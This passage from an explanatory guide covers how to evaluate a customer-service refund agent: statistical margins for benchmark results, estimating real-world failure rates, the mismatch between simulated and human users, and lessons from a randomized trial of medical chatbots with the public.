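The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this problem, AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the tasks in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider population of similar tasks. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. The refund shop needs benchmark accuracy for its tests at days 30 and 31, because it wants to know how the agent handles those exact cases. When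 it tests the agent on a sample of old complaints, it also wants to know how the agent will handle future ones, so it needs generalized accuracy too.

Miller had already treated test questions as a random draw from a larger population. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

(B + W ÷ K) ÷ n

where B is how much the tasks' true success rates vary, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Going from one run per task to two cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

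With the same values of B and W, 300 runs give these approximate margins of error:

| Design | Margin for these tasks | Margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 30 runs each | ±5 points | ±18 points |
| 100 tasks, 3 runs each | ±5 points | ±7 points |
| 300 tasks, 1 run each | ±5 points | ±6 points |

To estimate a general success rate, the shop should therefore write more tasks before it adds runs. It still needs repeated runs to measure consistency and pass^k, so 100 tasks with three to five runs each is a reasonable compromise.

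Language models averaged about 83% on two sets of problems in NIST's data. They were more consistent on each question in the set of word problems about tables than in the set of logic problems, but their scores varied more between questions. NIST separated the two kinds of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is. In its tests with 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions.

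Reworded versions of one task aren't independent either. If the shop tests twelve wordings of the kettle request, it should average their scores and count the average as one result. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the connection between questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

Lowering the temperature isn't a good way to get steadier results. In another of Miller's examples, setting it to zero makes the model always get right a question it had answered correctly 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it had answered correctly 40% of the time. Repeated runs then agree with each other, but the variance between questions triples.

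NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a second NIST document, a draft on how to run automated tests of models and agents. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

### Comparing normal and stressed runs

To measure the effect of stress, the shop should run the same tasks with and without it and compare the results task by task. Suppose it runs 100 tasks once under each condition:

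| | Passed under stress | Failed under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Passed normally | 80 | 10 |
| Failed normally | 2 | 8 |

The success rate falls from 90% to 82%. If the shop treats these as two unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the loss runs from −2 to 18 points, so the stress might have had no effect. If it uses a paired comparison instead, it records a difference of 1, 0 or −1 for each task and calculates the standard error of those differences. The interval then runs from 1 to 15 points, which is reasonable evidence of a real loss.

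Precision improves because some tasks are easy or hard under both conditions, and their difficulty cancels out. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty and recommends using it wherever possible. If the shop ran each task several times, it should average the task's runs under each condition before taking the difference.

The same method works for comparing two versions of the agent. It also shows which tasks had different results, so the shop can read the ten traces in which the agent failed only under stress.

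### When no violation turns up

For rare and serious mistakes, such as paying a stranger, the shop hopes to see none at all. But a clean result doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If 1% of runs contained a violation, the probability of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The upper 95% limit is therefore about 1%. In general, the limit after n clean runs is roughly 3 ÷ n:

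| Independent runs without a violation | Rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

For a shop with 1,000 refund chats a week, a violation rate of 1% would mean ten violations a week. A single violation in 300 runs raises the upper limit on that rate to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the grader catches every violation. If the grader catches only 83% of violations, the limit after 300 runs without a flag rises to about 1.2%. If the 300 runs are ten tasks repeated 30 times, the result is weak evidence of how the agent handles other kinds of request.

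The shop would need about 300,000 runs without a violation to show by testing alone that violations occur in fewer than one in 100,000 chats. Adding a limit to the payment tool takes far less work. If the tool can pay only the card used for the order, the shop can check that restriction directly instead of relying on the agent's behavior.

### From boundary tests to the failure rate in use

Most customers ask for refunds that are well within the rules, so if the refund agent fails 12% of its boundary tests, it won't necessarily fail 12% of customers.

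Pan and colleagues similarly point out that a count of reported AI failures isn't a rate unless somebody also recorded the exposure, meaning how much the system was used. They measure exposure in units such as working hours or tool calls, and for the refund agent the natural unit is the chat.

The shop can estimate the rate in use by sorting its real chats into groups that don't overlap, measuring the failure rate in each, and weighting it by the group's share of real chats. Suppose it makes 500 test runs:

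| Kind of request | Test runs | Failure rate in tests | Share of real chats | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, far from any limit | 100 | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Close to the 30-day limit | 200 | 15% | 6% | 0.9% |
| Close to the 200-dollar limit | 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Problem with identity | 100 | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |

The agent fails 12.2% of the test runs, but the weighted estimate for real chats is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 2.5%.

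That estimate depends heavily on the ordinary requests, which make up 90% of real chats. The agent failed one of 100 runs on them, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. These requests account for about 95% of the estimate's variance, even if every run is a separate task. The shop should keep testing near the limits to find faults, but it should add ordinary requests to estimate the failure rate in real use more precisely.

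Within each group, the tests have to resemble real chats. If every test near the 30-day limit involves a customer who lies about the date, while most real customers are simply late, the 15% overestimates the failure rate in real use. The shop should draw the test cases in each group at random from its records. It also needs a group for requests that don't fit elsewhere, because an untested kind of request has an unknown failure rate, which shouldn't be counted as zero.

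The weights can change too. Old complaints come only from people who bothered to write, and an agent that answers at midnight may attract different requests. Thieves who discover that the agent gives in to pressure will send many more fraudulent requests. The shop should report its results for deliberate attacks separate from the rest, because the share of attacks in past chats is a poor predictor of their share next month.

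The shop can estimate losses by multiplying each group's contribution by the average amount wrongly paid per failure. Mistakes near the 200-dollar limit may matter more by this measure, even though their contribution is only 0.1%.

Once the agent is in service, the shop should record the number of chats and failures in each group. It can then replace the estimated weights with real ones and compare the predicted 2.5% with the actual failure rate.

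## What simulated users can and cannot show

The refund shop's tests require hundreds of conversations, and testers usually have a language model, called a simulated user, play the customer. An agent may then score well partly because its simulated customers were patient and polite and had their order numbers ready.

### How testers build a simulated user, and why

The model that plays the customer receives an instruction with three parts. The goal states what the customer wants and knows. The persona describes the customer. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, used profiles with nine attributes, including age, personality, occupation and spending habits. The stopping rule determines when the conversation ends. τ-bench's simulated user sends a stop signal only once it has achieved its goal, so it can't simulate a customer who loses interest,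 as Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*. Wang and colleagues instead asked the model after every reply whether to stop.

To test the refund agent, the instructions for a simulated customer might read: "You want your money back for a kettle that came about two weeks ago. You don't have the order number. Give your postcode only if the agent asks. If nothing is settled after ten messages, leave." The customer's knowledge has gaps so that the agent has to ask questions.

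Simulated users are attractive mainly because they are fast and cheap. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the digital bank Nubank, where 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes on average. The bank tried 29 configurations of its agent in over 16,000 conversations. Wang and colleagues' 146 human participants spent two to three hours each and produced 2,124 conversations between them. Simulated users also let a tester give every version of an agent the same customers, although their wording will vary. No real customer has to deal with a bad version during these tests.

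### Replacing the simulated user with people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether results with simulated customers match results with people. They used τ-bench's shop and kept the agent fixed (GPT-4o). First they changed only the model that played the customer, and ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
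|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent's score rose by almost nine points even though the agent hadn't changed. Similarly, in *GAUGE* (2026), the same agent averaged 0.32 with a Claude model as the customer and 0.21 with GPT-5.4. Comparisons seem to depend less on the simulator than absolute scores do. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), which measured how much human participation helps an agent, changing the simulator on 60 tasks altered the size of the benefit but not its direction. A shop that compares two versions of its agent should therefore use the same simulator for both.

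To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks into six levels by how many of the five runs succeeded. They picked three tasks from each level, 18 in all. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in four tasks each. Most groups had about 40 people.

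To measure how well the simulated results match the human ones, the researchers adapted a formula for calibration error:

error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. Suppose the refund shop finds the following:

| Difficulty | Share of human conversations | Success with people | Success with simulated users |
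|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 96% |
| Medium | 30% | 70% | 82% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 40% |

The error is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.6 points. The overall success rates, 76% and 80.6%, differ by only 4.6 points because the simulator is too easy on some tasks and too hard on others, and these errors partly cancel out.

The error for US participants was 15.1 points. The largest gaps were on tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, where it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on those it had completed 60% of the time, where it succeeded with only 39.0%.

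### Differences between groups of people

The agent served some groups much worse than others, and the simulated users were a poorer guide to those groups:

| US participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The difference in success remained statistically significant (p < 0.001) after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent also more often chose the right action but entered wrong details (39.0% of conversations against 25.2%).

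The study doesn't establish that dialect caused the gap. The researchers recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, and the groups may have differed in other ways, including how they approached the role-play. Whatever the cause, a shop's simulated customers would not have revealed the problem.

Participants outside the United States were all aged 18 to 34. Success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, compared with 49.2% and 41.0% for the two US groups of that age. The differences between countries were not significant. But with about 160 conversations per group, the margin of error on a difference is at least 11 points, so the study could easily have missed a five-point gap.

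Telling the simulator where the customer comes from did not consistently reduce the calibration error. When the researchers added a typical name and a city to the instruction, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to find the cause of each failure. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. People contributed to failures by misunderstanding the task, expressing themselves ambiguously or doing only part of what the instruction asked. A company that tests only with simulated users may therefore spend its time fixing the agent's tool calls when it should be making the agent better at clearing up confusion. The simulated user alone caused 40.0% of the failures in simulation, so testers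 should read a failed run before blaming the agent.

### Four ways in which simulated customers behave differently

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, three people per task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then they put 31 language models in the customer's place and compared behavior in four areas:

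| Area | What the researchers counted | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| | Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

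In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and a postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. When the agent made a mistake, people tended to repeat themselves or complain, while the simulated users apologized and suggested something else. Wang and colleagues had found a related difference in planning tasks, where people mostly worked step by step and simulated users more often asked for a complete plan.

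The researchers combined their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each behavior, the similarity between a simulator's value M and the human value H is

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3 = 47.6. The score for each of the four areas is the average of its similarities. The index is the mean of six scores: those four, one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and one for calibration (100 minus the error in points).

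The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models did not always simulate customers better. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, but Claude Opus 4 scored only 59.2.

An average of six such different measures can be misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, yet its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people. It didn't write like a customer, but the agent succeeded about as often with it as with people. A shop that needs a success rate should look at calibration, and one that wants to know how its agent handles terse or angry messages should look at behavior.

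The behavioral scores are rough. The researchers counted words and patterns, so the fourth area includes changes of approach unrelated to any error by the agent. The index also compares group averages, so a simulator can get close to the human average without reproducing the variety among people.

### Ratings, and what the automatic score misses

Participants rated the agent after each conversation. GPT-5.1, rating the agent in the same way, was much more generous. It overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. *GAUGE* similarly found that a model standing in for the customer rated many failed runs as satisfactory. The refund shop should not report a simulated satisfaction score as if customers had given it.

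People's judgments were also only weakly related to τ-bench's automatic score. Of the conversations scored as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. Of those scored as passes, they considered 33% failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were nearly the same for passed and failed conversations.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues reasonably conclude that the automatic score misses most of what users care about. But the users weren't necessarily right about the outcome, because they couldn't see what a correct result required. A customer who is refunded 54 dollars for a 45-dollar kettle may be pleased even though the amount is wrong. The answer keys in this version of τ-bench also contain known errors. A refund shop needs both the automatic score and customers' ratings, because the payment record shows whether the amount was right, but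 only customers can say whether they feel the matter is settled.

### Too hard or too easy?

The two studies seem to disagree. Seshadri and colleagues found that, on the hardest tasks, simulated users made the agent look worse than it was. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode". The agent succeeded with 63.6% of people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

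Much of the disagreement comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks. The hardest level consisted of tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and those same runs supplied the simulated success rate of 0%, so the rate with real people could not be lower. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so even a second round of simulation would probably have produced a higher success rate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues avoided most of this problem by defining difficulty as the average success rate across all their simulators.

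Chance is a less convincing explanation at the 60% level. The agent averaged about 68% over all shop tasks, so a repeat would more likely have raised the rate than lowered it to 39.0%. However, that level contains only three tasks.

In both studies, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the average success rate was 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with US participants. The simulated average was 50% by design, because they chose equal numbers of tasks across simulated success rates from 0% to 100%. In the other study, the gap was as large as 14 points. The size of the gap depends on the simulator, the agent and the tasks, so subtracting a fixed correction from simulated results would be unreliable.

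### People who play a part are not customers either

Both studies compared simulated users with paid participants acting out tasks that were not their own, so a participant whose refund failed lost nothing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge had accepted as good role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable, so it may have removed some conversations with natural but careless customers. The agents are also dated, since GPT-4o comes from 2024, and newer agents may handle confused customers better.

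Chen avoided role-play by using 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. A language model received a real conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 steps closer to buying than the real ones for customers who eventually bought, and 0.40 steps closer for those who didn't. The real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages and the simulated ones in 13.5%.

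Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the average error to a fifth, but most of the difference between buyers and non-buyers remained because the simulator now made buyers too reluctant. A customer seeking a refund has a stronger reason to stay than someone listening to a sales pitch, but the shop should still expect fewer simulated customers than real ones to give up halfway.

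Simulated customers can also give in too easily. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that one GPT simulator changed its behavior far less than real users when the assistant disagreed with it, and even corrected the false position it was supposed to defend. Another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like real users. In a test with a dishonest customer, if the simulated user should insist that the kettle arrived on day 29 but admits it was day 31, the agent passes without facing any pressure.

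Later work on real chat logs confirms the gap in behavior. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. On a measure of difference in the mix of behaviors, two sets of real coding users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. Combining simulators with complementary habits narrowed the gap. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which used 1,000 real dialogues from 16 fields, found that simulated users also miss behavior specific to a field. Neither Mehri and colleagues nor Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared dialects, so the dialect gap that Seshadri and colleagues found still needs to be replicated.

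### The case for simulation

One response is to train the simulator on conversations with real customers. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 87,000 support conversations from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared conversations without knowing which were real. They rated the best model almost as realistic as the real customers (1,103 points against 1,111, on a scale like the one used to rate chess players). GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 845.

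A program trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones classified 97.7% of whole conversations correctly. Each simulated conversation looked plausible, but as a group they differed from the real ones in ways people didn't notice. Some of those differences may come from the simulated support worker rather than the customer, because the same model played both. The real customers were also writing to people, and might write differently to an AI agent.

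Assistants tend to score lower when the simulated users they are tested with have been trained on real conversations. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators hide assistants' weaknesses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found lower success rates with four specialized simulators, but attributed this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. One simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that a simulator is realistic.

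A simulator may be useful without being realistic. At Nubank, 89.0% of real customers wrote 50 words or fewer per conversation, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones, and staff correctly sorted 77 of 100 transcripts into real and simulated. Yet the simulator identified the best and worst of four agent versions that had already served customers, and its failure scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. A simpler simulator that lacked the first one's planning software ranked the best version last.

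However, four versions are a small sample. The simulator put five of the six pairs in the right order, and ranking the versions at random would do at least that well one time in six. Nubank also used simulation to choose a new model for its agent. In a live trial, the share of customers who settled their case without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. This shows that the process led to a good choice, but not that another process would have chosen worse. Two of the study's authors work for the company that sells the simulator.

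Simulated users match the behavior of groups better than that of individuals. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave each person's simulated twin the same tasks. The twins largely matched people's decisions on whether to buy, but only about 2% chose the same product as their human counterparts.

Realism matters least when simulated users are used to find faults. If a simulated customer talks the refund agent into paying on day 31, the agent has broken the rule, even if few real customers would have used those words. A test that finds no faults is much weaker evidence, because real customers may do things the simulator never tried.

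### Checking a simulator against a small human sample

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Any check on a simulator has to be able to detect a bad one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, for instance by changing their goal or telling them to approve broken work. The measures from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* caught none of the ten, and those from three other studies caught five or six. The team's own measures caught all ten, but the team had designed them with such faults in mind, and the simulated users were building things like web apps rather than seeking refunds. These measures cover whether the simulator ranks agents correctly, whether the simulated users as a group behave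 like real ones, and whether each one keeps to its goal, limits and character.

The refund shop could proceed like this:

1. Decide what the simulator is for. Finding faults requires plausible messages, choosing between versions requires the right order, and predicting a success rate requires good calibration.
2. Choose about 20 tasks from easy to hard, including some in which the agent should refuse. Judge their difficulty from runs that play no part in the comparison.
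3. Have 40 people complete four tasks each, and run the simulator equally often on the same tasks with the same agent and grader. Repeat this with a second model as the customer.
4. Compare success at each level of difficulty with the calibration formula. Then split the people into two halves and compare those, because chance alone produces some error.
5. Compare message length, the details in the first message, objections, and how many customers leave before the end.
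6. Read the failed conversations and some successful ones. Check whether the simulated customer kept to its facts and who caused each failure.
7. Spoil the simulator on purpose, for example by telling it to accept a refund that is ten dollars short. If steps 4 to 6 don't reveal the change, the check is too weak.
8. If the simulator needs adjusting, use half of the human conversations for that and the other half to test the result. In an experiment by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, an instruction to behave more like real customers made GPT-5-mini less polite but too uncertain, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

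A sample of this size reveals only large errors. If the agent succeeds in 70% of 160 conversations with people and 80% of 160 with simulated users, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 19 points. In practice it is wider, because each person contributes four conversations. For a group of customers that supplies only 40 of the conversations, the margin is about 19 points either way. The shop therefore can't certify from this sample that its simulator represents a group such as second-language writers, and it needs more people from that group to learn how the agent serves them.

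If the simulator ranks two versions of the agent correctly but overstates both success rates, the shop can use it to choose between them and leave the rates out of its report. The shop should repeat the check whenever it changes the model that plays the customer, and after any major change to the agent, since the new agent may ask questions that the simulated customers didn't have to answer before.

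## Running a trial with representative users

A sample of 40 people can show that a simulator is badly wrong, but the shop can learn little from it about how its own customers will fare. To find that out, the shop needs a trial in which people who resemble its customers use the agent on set tasks while a comparison group does the same tasks without it. A detailed example comes from medicine, although it involved chatbots that only gave advice rather than agents that act.

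### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a symptom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the best of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

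The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person completed one or two scenarios, until every group had supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

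The control group's figure for conditions in this table comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a chatbot | 47% | no significant difference from people using a model |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming a condition than people without one, and no better at choosing a response. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

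The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% may exaggerate how much accuracy was lost in the conversations. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favors longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of response doesn't have this problem, because everyone picked one option out of five. GPT-4o alone chose correctly in 64.7% of cases, and its users scored at least 20 points lower. Llama 3 alone chose correctly in 48.8%, which was not significantly better than its users' score.

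### Where the exchange broke down

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with people. The success rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points before the model made a useful suggestion, and by at least another 34 between the suggestion and the person's final answer.

The first loss came largely from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

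The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. That seems unfair to the users, because the researchers had counted incomplete opening messages, and a doctor who received one would ask follow-up questions. Bean told the newspaper that chatbots should do the same.

In another case, two people were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and sent the other to emergency care. Only the second person had written that the headache came on suddenly. That detail matters medically, so the model had some reason to respond differently, although Bean and colleagues present the difference as inconsistency. The model's mistake was to reassure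 the first person without asking how the headache began.

The second loss occurred because people couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people chose only slightly better than chance. Some users narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Others noticed a mistake and redirected the model.

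The refund shop can look for the same two losses. For each failed conversation, it should record whether the customer gave the agent the facts it needed, whether the agent proposed the right action, and whether the customer understood and accepted it.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. An exam question supplies the relevant findings and lists the right answer among the options, so nobody has to decide what to mention or which suggestion to believe. The exam therefore can't detect the mistakes people make in either decision.

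The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They were also too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

A useful simulator would at least show which scenarios are hard for people. When simulated patients did 10 points better on a scenario, people chose the right response only 2 to 3 points more often and were no better at naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the upper ends of their intervals are only about 6 points. The experiment tested one simulator with one set of instructions, so a better one might match people's results more closely.

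### Whether the result still holds

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its results were published in February 2026, when the models were old. OpenAI told The New York Times that it had phased out the model in the trial and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions could reduce the first loss, but wouldn't by themselves help people choose between suggestions.

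In the same article, Ethan Goh of Stanford University raised another objection, that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up case. It isn't obvious which way this would change the result. Someone with a real pain can answer questions about it that a scenario doesn't cover, but may be too frightened to describe it clearly.

Several newer tests used models without any users, and they found errors in opposite directions. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, underestimated more than half of the emergencies in one study. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study in which almost all ChatGPT versions recommended care too often, and newer versions weren't necessarily better. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes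 measured triage failure* (2026) ran 60 written cases on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with different wordings and answer formats, and found that the format affects the measured failure rate.

A larger trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology may show whether the Oxford result holds elsewhere. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare chatbots with internet searches, and finished in July 2025.

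People with medical training don't always gain from a model either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and a later one in which AI helped doctors, but doctors with AI didn't clearly do better than the AI alone. But *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that 34 students with a language model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. The students may have known better than the Oxford participants which facts mattered.

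The Oxford percentages therefore shouldn't serve as estimates for current chatbots, let alone for a refund agent. But the trial does show that a model's results alone can be a poor guide to what people achieve with it, and it shows how a tester can find out what they achieve.

### Deciding whom the participants should represent

A representative sample can reflect a whole population. Bean and colleagues matched each group to the demographics of UK adults, which suits a service that anyone might use. The refund shop serves only its own customers, who may be younger than the general population or more likely to write in a second language. It should therefore compare its sample with its order records and include people who contacted it by phone, since the agent may have to serve them next year.

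Studying actual users gets closer still to real use. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients who used chatbots for their own health concerns. It asked them for transcripts, their reasons for asking, how the chatbot had affected their emotional state, and what their doctors said. A diary study like this can reveal requests that testers wouldn't have thought of. But it is a poor way to measure a success rate, because the researcher doesn't control the tasks and often can't be certain of the right answer.

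A trial can also focus on the people whom a failure is most likely to affect or would harm most. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has experience with identifying such groups because companies must show that people can safely use their medical devices. Its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), dates from 2016, and the agency revised it in August 2026. In the 2016 text, the FDA treats user groups as distinct if their characteristics would probably affect how they interact with the device or if they perform different tasks with it. It mentions age, literacy and impairments, and gives the example of people whose diabetes has damaged their eyesight.

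The refund shop should therefore recruit extra second-language writers, older customers, people who use a screen reader and people who return gifts that somebody else ordered, because a sample that mirrors all customers would contain too few of them. To estimate the overall success rate, it can then weight each group's result by that group's share of customers, as it does with the boundary tests.

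### How many people the trial needs

The number depends on whether the shop wants to find problems, estimate a success rate or compare groups. The best-known advice concerns only the first. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, gives a formula for the number of usability problems that n people reveal:

problems found = N × (1 − (1 − L)ⁿ)

Nielsen estimated that one person reveals 31% of a design's problems on average, so five people find about 85%. He advised testing with five people, fixing the problems they find and testing again with another five, because three small rounds improve a design more than one test with 15 people.

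A small trial can find many more or fewer problems than average, depending on which users happen to take part. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. With sets of 20, even the worst found 95%.

The formula also treats all problems as equally easy to find. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants meets it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

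| Users affected | Chance with 5 people | Chance with 15 people | People needed for an 85% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 87% | 99.8% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 79% | 18 |
| 1 in 50 | 10% | 26% | 94 |

According to MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, the five-user rule applies only to obvious problems, and a tester who changes the users or the tasks has to start again. The rule is even less reliable for agents because they vary between runs. If a question would confuse one customer in three, but the agent asks it in only half of its conversations, each session has a one in six chance of revealing the problem. Five people would then find it only 60% of the time.

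The FDA's 2016 guidance sets a minimum of 15 people for each distinct user group. It cites Faulkner's data, in which groups of 15 found at least 90% of the known problems and 97% on average. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the August revision left the core expectations for these tests unchanged. The FDA describes this testing as mainly qualitative: observers look for the cause of each error rather than measuring how often it happens. Fifteen people would be far too few to measure that, because even if all 15 succeeded at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

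Estimating an average success rate takes more people. For a rate near 50%, a margin of 10 points either way requires about 96 independent results, and a margin of 5 points requires 384. If each person does several tasks, the results aren't fully independent, because someone who struggles with one task is more likely to struggle with the next. With m tasks per person and a correlation r between one person's results, the required number of results grows by the factor

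1 + (m − 1) × r
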